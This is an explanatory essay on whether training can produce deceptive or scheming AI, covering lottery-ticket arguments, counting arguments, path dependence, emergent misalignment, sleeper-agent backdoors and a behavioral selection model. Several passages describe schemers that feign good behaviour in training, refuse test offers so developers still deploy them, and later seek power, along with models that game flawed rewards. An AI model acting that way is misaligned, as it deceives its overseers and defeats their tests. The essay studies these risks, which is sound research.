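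A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems the models had solved. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same for programs that had to pass a set of tests, which are also hard to get right by guessing.

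Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence includes a test, on only two problems, in which the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised success at every k, so it seems to have added something.

Reinforcement learning should mostly amplify abilities the model already has, because it can only reward answers that the model produces. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight contains a correct answer about 0.8% of the time. In the other batches every answer fails, and GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the batch average, has nothing to reinforce.

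But this obstacle can shrink during training. A model that learns to solve easy problems reliably may begin to solve harder ones often enough to earn rewards for those too. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model can't. A team at NVIDIA soon reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it could. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed at no matter how many attempts they allowed. Zhu and colleagues found that this run left 38% of the weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for other runs from the same starting model.

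*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way past the obstacle. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Success rates rose at both one and 256 attempts in three model families. But the teacher supplies outside information, as in distillation, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can add the same abilities.

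Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. Even if the base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning that raised a success rate from one in a billion to one in two would count as amplification, but for any practical purpose the model would have gained an ability.

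Pass@k is also weak evidence about mechanism, because fine-tuning could build a new circuit that produces answers the base model occasionally reached some other way. The measurements are good evidence that the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mainly selected among existing behaviours, making answers the model already gave more frequent, but they don't show how much it changed the computations behind those answers.

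### Choosing a character

The same question arises about a model's personality. To predict text by many authors, a language model has to learn how different kinds of people write and act. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

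The proposal resembles selection of functions, with pretraining supplying the prior. Each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have written it:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

The best-known support for the idea that fine-tuning selects among things pretraining built is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

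A small calculation shows how such narrow training could have such a broad effect. Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 0.1% and a helpful one with 99.9%, and the malicious one is ten times as likely to insert a security hole that the user didn't ask for. After five examples of such code, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the malicious character, so the model takes on all of that character's other habits too. If the user asked for the insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely change.

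After Betley's group fine-tuned a real model on 6,000 examples, most of its answers to the selected questions still weren't malicious, so it had not simply switched from one character to another. The group considers a full explanation an open problem. OpenAI researchers later found a direction in the model's internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona", and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model misbehaved. This suggests that at least part of the broad change in behavior depends on something pretraining had already built.

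The results of Gröger and colleagues fit this picture. When they used LoRA to fine-tune models for behaviours such as answering in a given language, persona or format, the part of LoRA's change that is identical for every input kept 88% of the gain by itself. They also trained shifts for 75 behaviours, including personas, in 14 models and compared which behaviours lay close together in each model. The arrangements were similar even between models from different families. Those models started from different random weights, so the arrangement more likely reflects the text they learned from than anything particular to one initialization.

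Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open whether choosing a character accounts for everything fine-tuning does, and in particular whether a model could have sources of agency outside the assistant character. They also accept that the answer could change as training methods change. Extended reinforcement learning is the hardest case for their proposal, because it can reward behaviour that no author in the pretraining text displayed.

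## Could a deceptive subnetwork be present before training?

A scheming system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* compares such a system to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about a lifetime of eating popping candy. The student knows how the school works and shows perfect manners until graduation, so the school can't tell this student from one who cares about manners.

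In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski (2021) lists five conditions that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sets for "deceptive alignment":

1. The system contains an optimizer, which searches for ways to achieve an objective.
2. That objective differs from the training objective.
3. It extends over many rounds of training.
4. The system understands the training process and its own place in it.
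5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

Demski's argument uses a looser idea, the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. A network can fit that description without planning.

### The argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Call the actual training regime T.
2. Someone clever enough could construct another regime, T′, that makes the network behave almost identically on T's examples but harmfully on some others.
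3. Lottery-ticket thinking suggests that the ticket that lets T′ work is already in the network when training on T begins.
4. Training on T could plausibly find this ticket too. It performs well on T, so nothing in T counts against it.

If all this is right, ordinary training may well produce a network that behaves as if it had been trained on T′. Demski devised the argument to discredit one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but by the time he published it he was no longer sure the conclusion was silly.

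The second step is the most secure. A reader pointed Demski to backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. In a summary of Demski's post, Alex Flint treats a dense network as a weighted combination of a huge number of sparse subnetworks, and takes the success of backdoor attacks as a sign that some of these may be deceptive from the start. But the attacker trains the network on the harmful behaviour, so a successful attack is equally good evidence that training built the deceptive subnetwork.

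### Outnumbered tickets

One objection in the discussion under Demski's post is that even if the deceptive ticket exists, benign tickets could outnumber it, so the network as a whole would behave well. Whether the benign tickets would prevail depends on how training combines tickets.

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of ten tickets, nine benign and one deceptive. On every example in T, all ten give the correct answer, 1. On a trigger outside T, the benign tickets still give 1, but the deceptive one gives −1. Each benign ticket starts with a strength of 0.010 and the deceptive one starts with 0.012. The strengths grow until they add up to 1.

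- If training adjusts only the strengths, all ten receive the same gradient and grow by the same amount. The deceptive ticket ends with 10% of the total, and the output on the trigger is about 0.8.
- If each strength grows in proportion to its own square, the deceptive ticket ends with 52%, and the output on the trigger is slightly negative. A 20% head start has beaten a nine-to-one majority.
- If training instead picks one fitting ticket at random, it picks the deceptive one in a tenth of runs.

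Demski replied that outnumbering might be a good answer if the math worked out for the method used. In this example, it works out for only the first of the three training methods.

### Tickets that become deceptive

Another objection is that the ticket may become deceptive only under T′. The commenter compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could condition you to turn violent at a codeword and act normally otherwise. Whatever makes this possible is already inside you, but it is just you, and the codeword does nothing unless someone conditions you.

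Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a winning ticket still needs training, and that it would relieve the worry. He thought it was a worse fit for the tangent-space version, in which the tickets are finished functions in the network's linear approximation.

The fourth step has a problem even in that version, because a lazy network goes to the weights nearest its starting point that fit its data. Suppose two weights start at zero and move by u and v, the output on T is u, and the output on the trigger is u + v. Training on T requires u = 1, and the nearest solution is (1, 0), which also gives 1 on the trigger. T′ additionally requires −1 on the trigger, and its solution is (1, −2), more than twice as far from the start. Adding a requirement can never bring the nearest solution closer. Unless the nearest fit to T already misbehaves on the trigger, training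 on T will not reach the T′ solution.

### Why the starting state matters

Demski makes a broader point about arguments that training can keep a system inside a safe "basin". These arguments have to show that the network starts inside the basin and that each training step keeps it there. Demski says most proposals focus on the training steps and may simply assume that a random network isn't deceptive.

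He illustrated the difficulty by supposing that a big network works as a large ensemble of hypotheses, and that learning searches them for a good one. A network big enough to learn either honest or deceptive behaviour might then contain both hypotheses at initialization. If it did, a method that works only when no deception is present could not be used even at the start of training.

A commenter replied that the important question is how much deception it takes to hijack training. If a model already deceives skilfully, making it slightly less deceptive would raise the loss, so SGD would push it towards more deception. A faint tendency to deceive gives a model no advantage, just as bad liars don't benefit from lying, and small updates could lower the loss without strengthening the tendency. Demski accepted this but noted that the threshold differs between training methods, so anyone making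 a basin argument has to address where it lies.

This makes the starting condition easier to meet, since the network only has to begin below the threshold, but it also has to stay there. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that an initially aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even when developers select those modifications using fixed, unreliable measures of alignment. Where this happens, a safe starting state isn't enough.

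### Do gradients favour simpler candidates?

Demski returned to the argument in 2022, in the comments on his post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He suggested that in a large enough network, random subnetworks already implement both the desired hypothesis and an undesired one that models the training process and aims for high reward. Training would then have to distinguish between them using gradients.

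Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the existence of a deceptive subnetwork wasn't enough. Each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and he expected most of that movement to go toward things simpler than a model of the training process.

Demski called this a crux. If there were good reason to believe that some measure of simplicity excluded models of the training process, he would regard the problem of deceptive optimizers as basically solved. But he doubted that the obvious measures would exclude them. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe quite plausibly models that universe, including the training process. Small circuits that perform complex tasks tend to work like algorithms rather than lookup tables, so they too would model the world in some depth.

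Turner then clarified that his claim was about the order in which things develop. Simple features such as edge detectors form first, because they receive gradients from many examples and take few steps to build. These features then influence what training builds next. The system might eventually model its training and deceive its trainers, "but not right away". On this account, training would have built any deception that appeared.

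Turner also objected that the argument proves too much. A subnetwork that modelled its training and cared about low loss would do well under any loss function, even a perfect one, so no loss function would be safe. One participant was willing to accept that conclusion. Turner's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a few early gradients could strengthen an enormous range of motivations and internal structures, so proponents have to explain why they would favor the one that models training.

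### What "contains" has to mean

In the discussion of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth distinguishes two senses in which a random network might contain a dog detector. Either some neuron already responds to dogs, or a detector appears once someone removes the right connections. Demski's third and fourth steps rely on different senses of "contain".

If "contains" means that a suitable mask exists, the third step is true for any small enough T′ network, but the existence theorems that make it true apply equally to honest networks. Wentworth illustrates this with a network in which every pair of neurons has several connections, each with twice the weight of the last. A mask can turn it into any circuit with the same number of neurons, yet it seems wrong to say that it contains anything useful. A participant in the discussion of Flint's summary remarked that even a rock contains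 deceptive agents in this sense.

The fourth step doesn't follow if the subnetwork exists only in this sense. Before anyone applies the mask, the subnetwork's neurons also receive signals from the rest of the network, so their activity barely correlates with what they would detect in isolation. SGD therefore has no basis for strengthening them for that purpose. One of Wentworth's readers answered that a connection's gradient reflects its contribution to all the good and bad subnetworks it belongs to. But each connection belongs to a vast number of both honest and deceptive subnetworks, so strengthening it doesn't single out any one subnetwork.

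Size is another obstacle, because the random network has to be larger than its target. Pensia and colleagues needed about nine random numbers per target weight for their digit network. At that ratio, a random network with 100 billion weights has room for a target with about 11 billion. But the deceptive ticket has to do as well on T as a fully trained network, which can use all 100 billion weights.

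If "contains" means that a part already affects the network's outputs and receives gradient, the fourth step becomes much more plausible, but the third needs evidence that nobody has produced for anything as complex as an agent. Wentworth finds it plausible that some random neurons detect edges, and in modular addition every neuron starts with all the candidate frequencies. Hubinger's conditions require far more, including knowledge of the training process before the network has received any data. If this knowledge amounts to 1,000 bits after allowing for all the ways to encode it, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, the chance of finding it in a given place is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The chance of finding it in any of a trillion places is still only about 10⁻²⁸⁹.

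Demski's appeal to large networks therefore depends on how quickly extra size helps. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports his related point about whether lottery tickets would explain the benefits of scale. If ticket quality is normally distributed, good tickets become more common only slowly as networks grow, but with a long-tailed distribution they could become common faster. Under a normal distribution, the best of a million tickets is typically about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of a trillion only about 7.0.

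A backdoor and a schemer also receive different gradients. Suppose part of a network acts only on a trigger that never appears in T. Its output on T is always zero, so the gradient on its output weight is also zero, and training on T neither removes nor strengthens it. In a schemer, the hidden goal produces the good behaviour, so training can strengthen the goal along with the behaviour. But the schemer must first be competent enough to work out what good behaviour is and produce it, and a random network doesn't have that competence.

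### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining removes much of this difficulty. A language model that has learned to write dialogue for con artists has machinery for deception. This machinery affects the model's outputs in the right context and can receive gradient. If fine-tuning selects among characters, as it does under the persona selection model, a deceptive character may be one of the candidates.

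Demski discussed an early version of this possibility with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. When a prompt contained spelling mistakes, GPT-3 would continue with more of them, and he expected the same of reasoning mistakes. He argued that if fine-tuning made the model much more helpful, it had probably been able to give better answers all along. The later results with shift adapters support this for many behaviours. But a model that copies mistakes because it has learned to predict text needn't have any goal of its own. Demski traced the behaviour to the training objective, and said that hidden information doesn't by itself imply an inner optimizer.

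A model can also write a schemer's lines without scheming. To scheme, the deceptive character would have to be active during fine-tuning, recognise that it was being fine-tuned and behave well for the sake of a later goal. Suppose the pretrained model gives 90% probability to an honest character, 9% to an openly malicious one and 1% to such a schemer. Examples of good behaviour rule out the malicious character, but the other two would produce the same examples. The schemer's probability rises only to 1.1%, and further examples of the same kind leave it there. Training doesn't select against the schemer, as Demski claims in the fourth step, but it doesn't favour it over the honest character either.

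In practice, the first updates might favour one over the other. In his opening comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Turner imagines rewarding a pretrained agent for approaching diamonds. He conjectures that the agent would know about training in general but wouldn't model its own training in detail. If the early updates strengthen its concept of a diamond, that concept soon accounts for the reward, and little gradient remains to build a circuit that models the training process. For example, if the diamond concept started at strength 0.1 and the training-process circuit at 0.001, and each grew in proportion to its strength until they totalled 1, the diamond concept would end at 0.99. The outcome could differ if pretraining had already given the agent a detailed model of its own training. Turner suggests checking this by identifying which concepts drive an agent's decisions before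 reinforcement learning, then observing which ones the rewards strengthen.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay revisiting arguments from early 2023, estimates a 1–5% chance that pretraining creates a coherent misaligned model, down from an earlier 5–10%. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement, and it doesn't cover later training on long tasks, which the essay treats as a separate danger because such tasks can reward gathering resources and power.

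## Which arguments about a trained system's goals depend on the answer?

Demski's argument assumes that a deceptive subnetwork exists before training starts. The better-known arguments about the goals of trained systems rest on selection of functions, selection by behaviour, or the building of new subnetworks, so they would be unaffected if every claim about lottery tickets were false.

### Counting goals

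Suppose a network learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could get a perfect training score by using either colour or shape. Hubinger (2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that networks reliably use colour, so something other than the training data, called the inductive bias of training, must determine which rule they learn. A schemer and an honest system may be just as hard to tell apart by their behaviour in training, so Hubinger asks which of them the inductive bias favours.

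Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its developers want. An internally aligned model succeeds because it has the same goals as they do. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what they want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal, and does what they want in order to get through training. Hubinger compares these models to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. Jesus follows the Bible because he shares God's values, Luther because he cares about what it says, and Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. There is only one possible Jesus and a few possible Luthers, but there are vastly more possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

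In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith describes a strict and a hazy form of this argument. In the strict form, more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer. In the hazy form, a model seems to have many ways of becoming a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He finds the hazy form more convincing, though he admits that it is "not especially principled".

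Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, and only about one in 10^(185 million) gets more than half of them right. A strict count therefore predicts failure on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalize.

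The count also implies that wider networks should do worse, since they can express more functions. In practice they usually do better if the initialization and learning rate suit the width.

### What to count

Hubinger answered that the right method is to count the ways of implementing each function, not the functions themselves. Suppose programs are 40 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the point where a program ends. A general rule that fits the data takes 10 bits, which leaves 30 bits free, so about a billion programs compute it. Memorizing the data takes 30 bits, and the remaining 10 specify the answers on new inputs, which gives 1,024 memorizing functions with one program each. The memorizing functions therefore outnumber the rule by 1,024 to 1, but the programs that compute the rule outnumber those that memorize by about a million to one.

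Counting weight settings gives the prior over functions. A counting argument based on this prior no longer implies that networks will overfit, but it also no longer implies that schemers are likely just because many schemers are possible.

To see how much the weighting matters, suppose that one honest goal and 1,000 scheming goals would all produce perfect training behaviour. If every goal counts equally, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. Now give a model that takes L bits to specify a prior weight of 2^(−L). The honest goal is complicated and takes 30 bits. Each scheming goal is simpler and takes 25, but a schemer may need x further bits for the machinery of scheming, such as planning far ahead and working out when to behave. The odds of a schemer are then

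1,000 × 2^(30 − 25 − x) = 32,000 × 2^(−x) to 1

A schemer is almost certain if x is 0, about as likely as not if x is 15, and 3% likely if x is 20. Having a thousand times as many goals offsets only ten bits.

Much of the disagreement is about the size of x. Hubinger's argument implies that x is near zero. He describes a model as a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals and a goal, and any capable model needs the first two. A deceptive model also doesn't have to store a description of what its developers want, because it can work that out while running. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued similarly that anyone asking about powerful AI has already assumed a system that can plan and deceive. Without that assumption, x could be large, and the prior would count heavily against schemers.

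Nobody has measured x, or anything like it, for a real network. Alex Turner accepts that measuring volume in weight space is better than counting functions, but points out that nobody knows what volume leads to scheming. Belrose asked for a counting argument based on the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that this would be the right sort of argument, but said it is hard to connect such a low-level prior to something like deception.

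Even if we measured volume correctly, we would learn only what random sampling would find. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, found that in small networks gradient descent does noticeably better on new data than random sampling does. Gradient descent's bias could favour honest models or schemers, and the image experiments don't show which.

### Counting under ignorance

The hazy form makes no claim about volume, so Belrose and Pope's parallel with overfitting doesn't refute it as directly. They argue that people could once have used the same reasoning to give overfitting substantial weight, since there seem to be many ways to overfit. Carlsmith accepts the comparison but thinks that giving overfitting that much weight would have been reasonable before anyone had the evidence.

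Carlsmith argued that SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence about scheming only if we can name the property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it. He compared this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting leisure activities would have misled us about what he did, but knowing that he golfed tells us little about which restaurant he chose.

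Belrose and Pope name some biases in training that might make scheming unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Scheming also seems to involve long chains of reasoning, which are hard to carry out if a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is far more confident than these considerations justify. A schemer's behaviour changes abruptly, but, as Carlsmith noted, its goal stays the same, so whether it counts as a smooth function depends on whether we describe its behaviour or its goal.

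The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to raise the problem of description more generally. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord at right angles there, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The share of possible goals that are dangerous likewise depends on the process that produces them.

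A commenter objected that almost any reasonable probability distribution over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share. The post's author replied that the same argument would apply to legs. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a vanishingly small fraction also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. This reply shows that a small share of the possibilities needn't mean a small probability, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour friendly goals as strongly as evolution favours legs.

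### Is there a goal to count?

These arguments assume that a trained system has a goal separate from its habits. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They think networks learn a collection of habits that apply in particular contexts, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. A general-purpose planner with a slot for any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information irrelevant to its current goal in case it became relevant to another.

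They also doubt that an internal objective would control behaviour in the way the word "objective" suggests. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system has enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick one that exploits flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, even though that would prevent lawsuits.

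Carlsmith replied that people sometimes have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York represents that goal and how the ticket serves it. If AI systems come to plan this way, their goals will be real enough for scheming. The scheming arguments therefore depend on training producing goal-directed planning by some means, but they don't require such a planner to exist already in the random network.

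### When the order of learning matters

Hubinger makes his case separately under two views of how training works. If path dependence is high, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns first. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution regardless of what happens early on. In 2022, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought the truth might be somewhere in between.

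If path dependence is high, one has to compare the routes to each kind of model by how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance. Hubinger starts every route with a model that has learned rough proxies for what its developers want. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to find the coin.

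A model can become internally aligned only if its proxies become perfect before it understands that it is in training. Once they are perfect, deception could not improve its performance. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each improvement to a proxy improves performance less than the last, and on hard tasks most of the early gains come from learning about the world. He therefore expects models to understand what their developers want before their proxies fully reflect it.

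Gradient descent can then improve performance by connecting this understanding to the model's decisions. One way is to replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the developers want, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother also has a pointer, but that pointer fails if the duckling sees a human first.

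The other way is to extend the proxies into the distant future. If a model's goal is to collect coins forever and it can detect that it is in training, it will do whatever training rewards so that it can collect coins later. In Hubinger's account, this single change makes the model use all its information about what its developers want. Its goal then no longer affects its training performance, so gradient descent does almost nothing to correct it.

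Long routes have more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 90% chance of happening in time, a ten-step route succeeds 35% of the time and a two-step route 81%. Hubinger's conclusion therefore depends on the deceptive route being short, which he makes plausible but doesn't demonstrate. Because gradient descent works by small changes, it will make a model's goals longer-term only if giving slightly more weight to the future slightly improves the model's behaviour. A model that isn't yet good at planning may get no such benefit.

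In this argument, training builds the proxies early and later extends or replaces them. A head start at initialization could affect which proxy forms first, as it affected which circles survived in modular addition, but the argument doesn't depend on one. It assumes only that what develops early, whatever its origin, changes what training builds next.

Hubinger thought that language models with only pretraining would probably not become deceptive. Predicting text may be a simple enough objective for a model to adopt directly. Fine-tuning for something like human approval sets a more complicated objective, so training has to go further before the model has an accurate proxy for it.

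### When the order doesn't matter

When path dependence is low, early advantages disappear and the prior over functions determines what training produces. Hubinger thinks the prior almost certainly includes two biases, one towards simple algorithms and one towards fast ones.

Simplicity favours the deceptive model because it can have any simple long-term goal. An internally aligned model has to specify everything its developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to what they want. The specification and the pointer both get longer as the developers' aims become more complicated, while the deceptive model's goal stays the same length.

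A preference for fast computation would favour honest models over deceptive ones, because a deceptive model needs extra computation to work out that behaving well now will serve its own goal later. But Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a preference. He cites a translation experiment in which models only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, while larger ones did better. This treats having few weights as a proxy for fast computation, which is a rough substitute at best.

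He later cited the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments as evidence that training doesn't remove deceptive reasoning simply because it takes extra computation. In those experiments, researchers trained language models to reason deceptively and misbehave after a trigger. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the deception in directly. A model that deceived to serve some other goal might respond differently to the same safety training.

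Hubinger doesn't claim to know how strongly the prior favours deception. He thinks developers might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, with fairly simple measures, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require them to redesign training altogether.

### Which kind of training do we have?

As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, some of which generalized alike and others completely differently. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings also sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing. As evidence of low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which the network eventually reaches the exact algorithm whatever it did earlier, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and random sampling agree closely.

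In modular addition, the starting weights affect which circles survive even when the trained networks give the same answers, which complicates the grokking example. So path dependence can be high for a network's parts and low for the function it computes. The function matters more for scheming, including its outputs in situations that never arose in training. Mingard and colleagues tested their networks on new images of the same kind as the training images, so the networks' agreement is weak evidence about how a system would behave if it discovered a real opportunity to seize power.

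### Reward as a cause of goals

Turner rejects the assumption, found in many arguments about reinforcement learning, that a system trained with rewards will come to want reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, as an inherent tendency of such systems.

Turner replies that reward mainly controls the size of each weight update. In the simplest algorithm, when the system takes action a in situation s and earns reward R, the update is

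θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. Suppose a single weight θ determines the probability of turning left, which is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ starts at 0, the probability is 50%, and the gradient after a left turn is 0.5. With a reward of 2 and a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.1 and the probability to 52.5%. The network has become more likely to turn left, but it never received the number 2 as an input, and nothing inside it has to represent reward. More advanced algorithms such as PPO replace R with a measure of how much better the outcome was than expected.

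On this view, each update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so the system's goals depend on what it was computing when the reward arrived. For example, the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but training strengthened going right. Langosco and colleagues (2023) found that putting the coin elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct the agent's mistake.

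This is a claim about building, since the updates form a habit of going right that needn't have existed in the random network. The updates also allow for path dependence. A system penalized early on for one form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned a higher reward.

Turner's argument shows that training doesn't automatically make a system pursue reward, but not that this outcome is unlikely. A pretrained language model already contains a good deal of information about machine learning, including what rewards are. If reasoning about reward ever helped such a model choose a rewarded action, the same update rule would strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledges that human brains learn from something like reward and that people often care about things closely tied to it. He calls this the strongest argument he knows for expecting AI systems to do the same.

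### Selection by behaviour alone

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (December 2025) puts these possibilities in one framework. It compares cognitive patterns by whether the actions they cause during training give those same patterns influence later. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the system's actions across many situations. One could measure this by removing the pattern and comparing the probabilities of each action. If the system grabs trash 90% of the time with a pattern and 50% without it, the standard measure of the difference (the KL divergence) is about 0.51 nats.

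For a coding agent whose reward combines passing tests with a score from another model, the causal graph looks roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → long-term goals

Predicting how well a pattern will do means working out which actions it would choose and following the graph's arrows to see how much those actions add to its influence in deployment. Often, locating the pattern's aim on the graph is enough. Suppose the pattern aims for a large number in the log file that records the agent's reward. If the agent can edit the file, doing so won't change the reward used in training, so the pattern gains nothing. If the agent can raise the number only by passing more tests, training strengthens the pattern.

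Under this graph, three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something further along the graph, such as long-term power, and want influence in deployment as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, in proportions that happen to earn the maximum reward.

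An agent with the motivations its developers intend usually earns slightly less reward than it could, because rewards are imperfect. For example, if a faulty test rewards wrong code, an agent that writes correct code will lose reward.

The three kinds behave differently only after training, when a schemer would probably try to gain power. A fitness-seeker would more likely keep responding to local incentives, and a kludge might behave much as before or quite differently, depending on its mixture of motives. The 2026 clarification adds that when observers see a model exploit a flaw in its reward, they often don't ask which of these motivations produced the behaviour.

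Training doesn't favor any one of several motivations that earn the same reward, so predicting which will result also requires priors. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, an intended motivation has a probability of 70%, a kludge 19%, reward-seeking 10% and scheming 1%. If training makes each of the last three ten times as likely relative to the intended motivation, the probabilities become 19%, 51%, 27% and 3%. The intended motivation is now much less likely, but a kludge is still 19 times as likely as scheming because training increased the weight of both by the same factor.

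The behavioral selection model's priors include what the trained system learned in pretraining, along with the arguments from simplicity, speed and counting. Some of these considerations can act through reward instead of as priors. Speed, for example, is a selection pressure when training penalizes long reasoning, but a prior when it comes from the number of layers in a transformer, which limits its reasoning whatever the reward. The dispute about counting also applies to the behavioral selection model, because the model treats the large number of possible schemers as a reason to expect scheming rather than fitness-seeking.

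Developers also select models by testing them. They might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, whereas a competent schemer would refuse so that developers would still deploy it. Such tests can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. But schemers can get caught if they mistake a test for a real opportunity.

The graph begins with the system's actions, so it doesn't matter whether a pattern existed in the random network, formed during pretraining or appeared one update earlier. The pattern does have to affect behaviour before reward can strengthen it, but this is a much weaker requirement than being present at initialization. The model therefore doesn't depend on how many useful parts random networks contain, if any.

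The model's omissions are more serious. The 2026 clarification acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about and revises its own goals, and says that this might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that ideas will spread between AI systems as they gain memory and better ways to communicate, and that these ideas will shape their motivations, much as culture shapes human motives beyond what evolution selected. Path dependence is another difficulty. If each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, a graph of one typical training episode can't show how motivations develop throughout training.

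| Argument | What it requires | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's argument that a deceptive subnetwork is present at the start | Selection of parts | Redrawing the starting weights of the parts that later become deceptive makes no difference to how often deception forms |
| Strict counting argument for scheming | Selection of functions, with every goal equally likely | Networks generalize, which already counts against it |
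| Weighted counting argument, and Hubinger's case for low path dependence | Selection of functions, with a prior that favours simple goals | Honest solutions fill more of the weight space than scheming ones, or runs that fit the same data behave differently in new situations |
| Hazy counting argument | Ignorance about which goals training favours, but no particular sense of selection | Good evidence that training disfavours scheming |
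| Hubinger's case for high path dependence | Building, in an order that affects the result | Runs with different starting weights and data orders behave alike in new situations |
| Turner's view that reward shapes cognition | Building | Systems reliably come to seek reward, whatever they were computing when rewards arrived |
| Behavioral selection model | Selection by behaviour | Motivations persist although rivals that the system has tried earn more reward, or reflection changes them more than training does |
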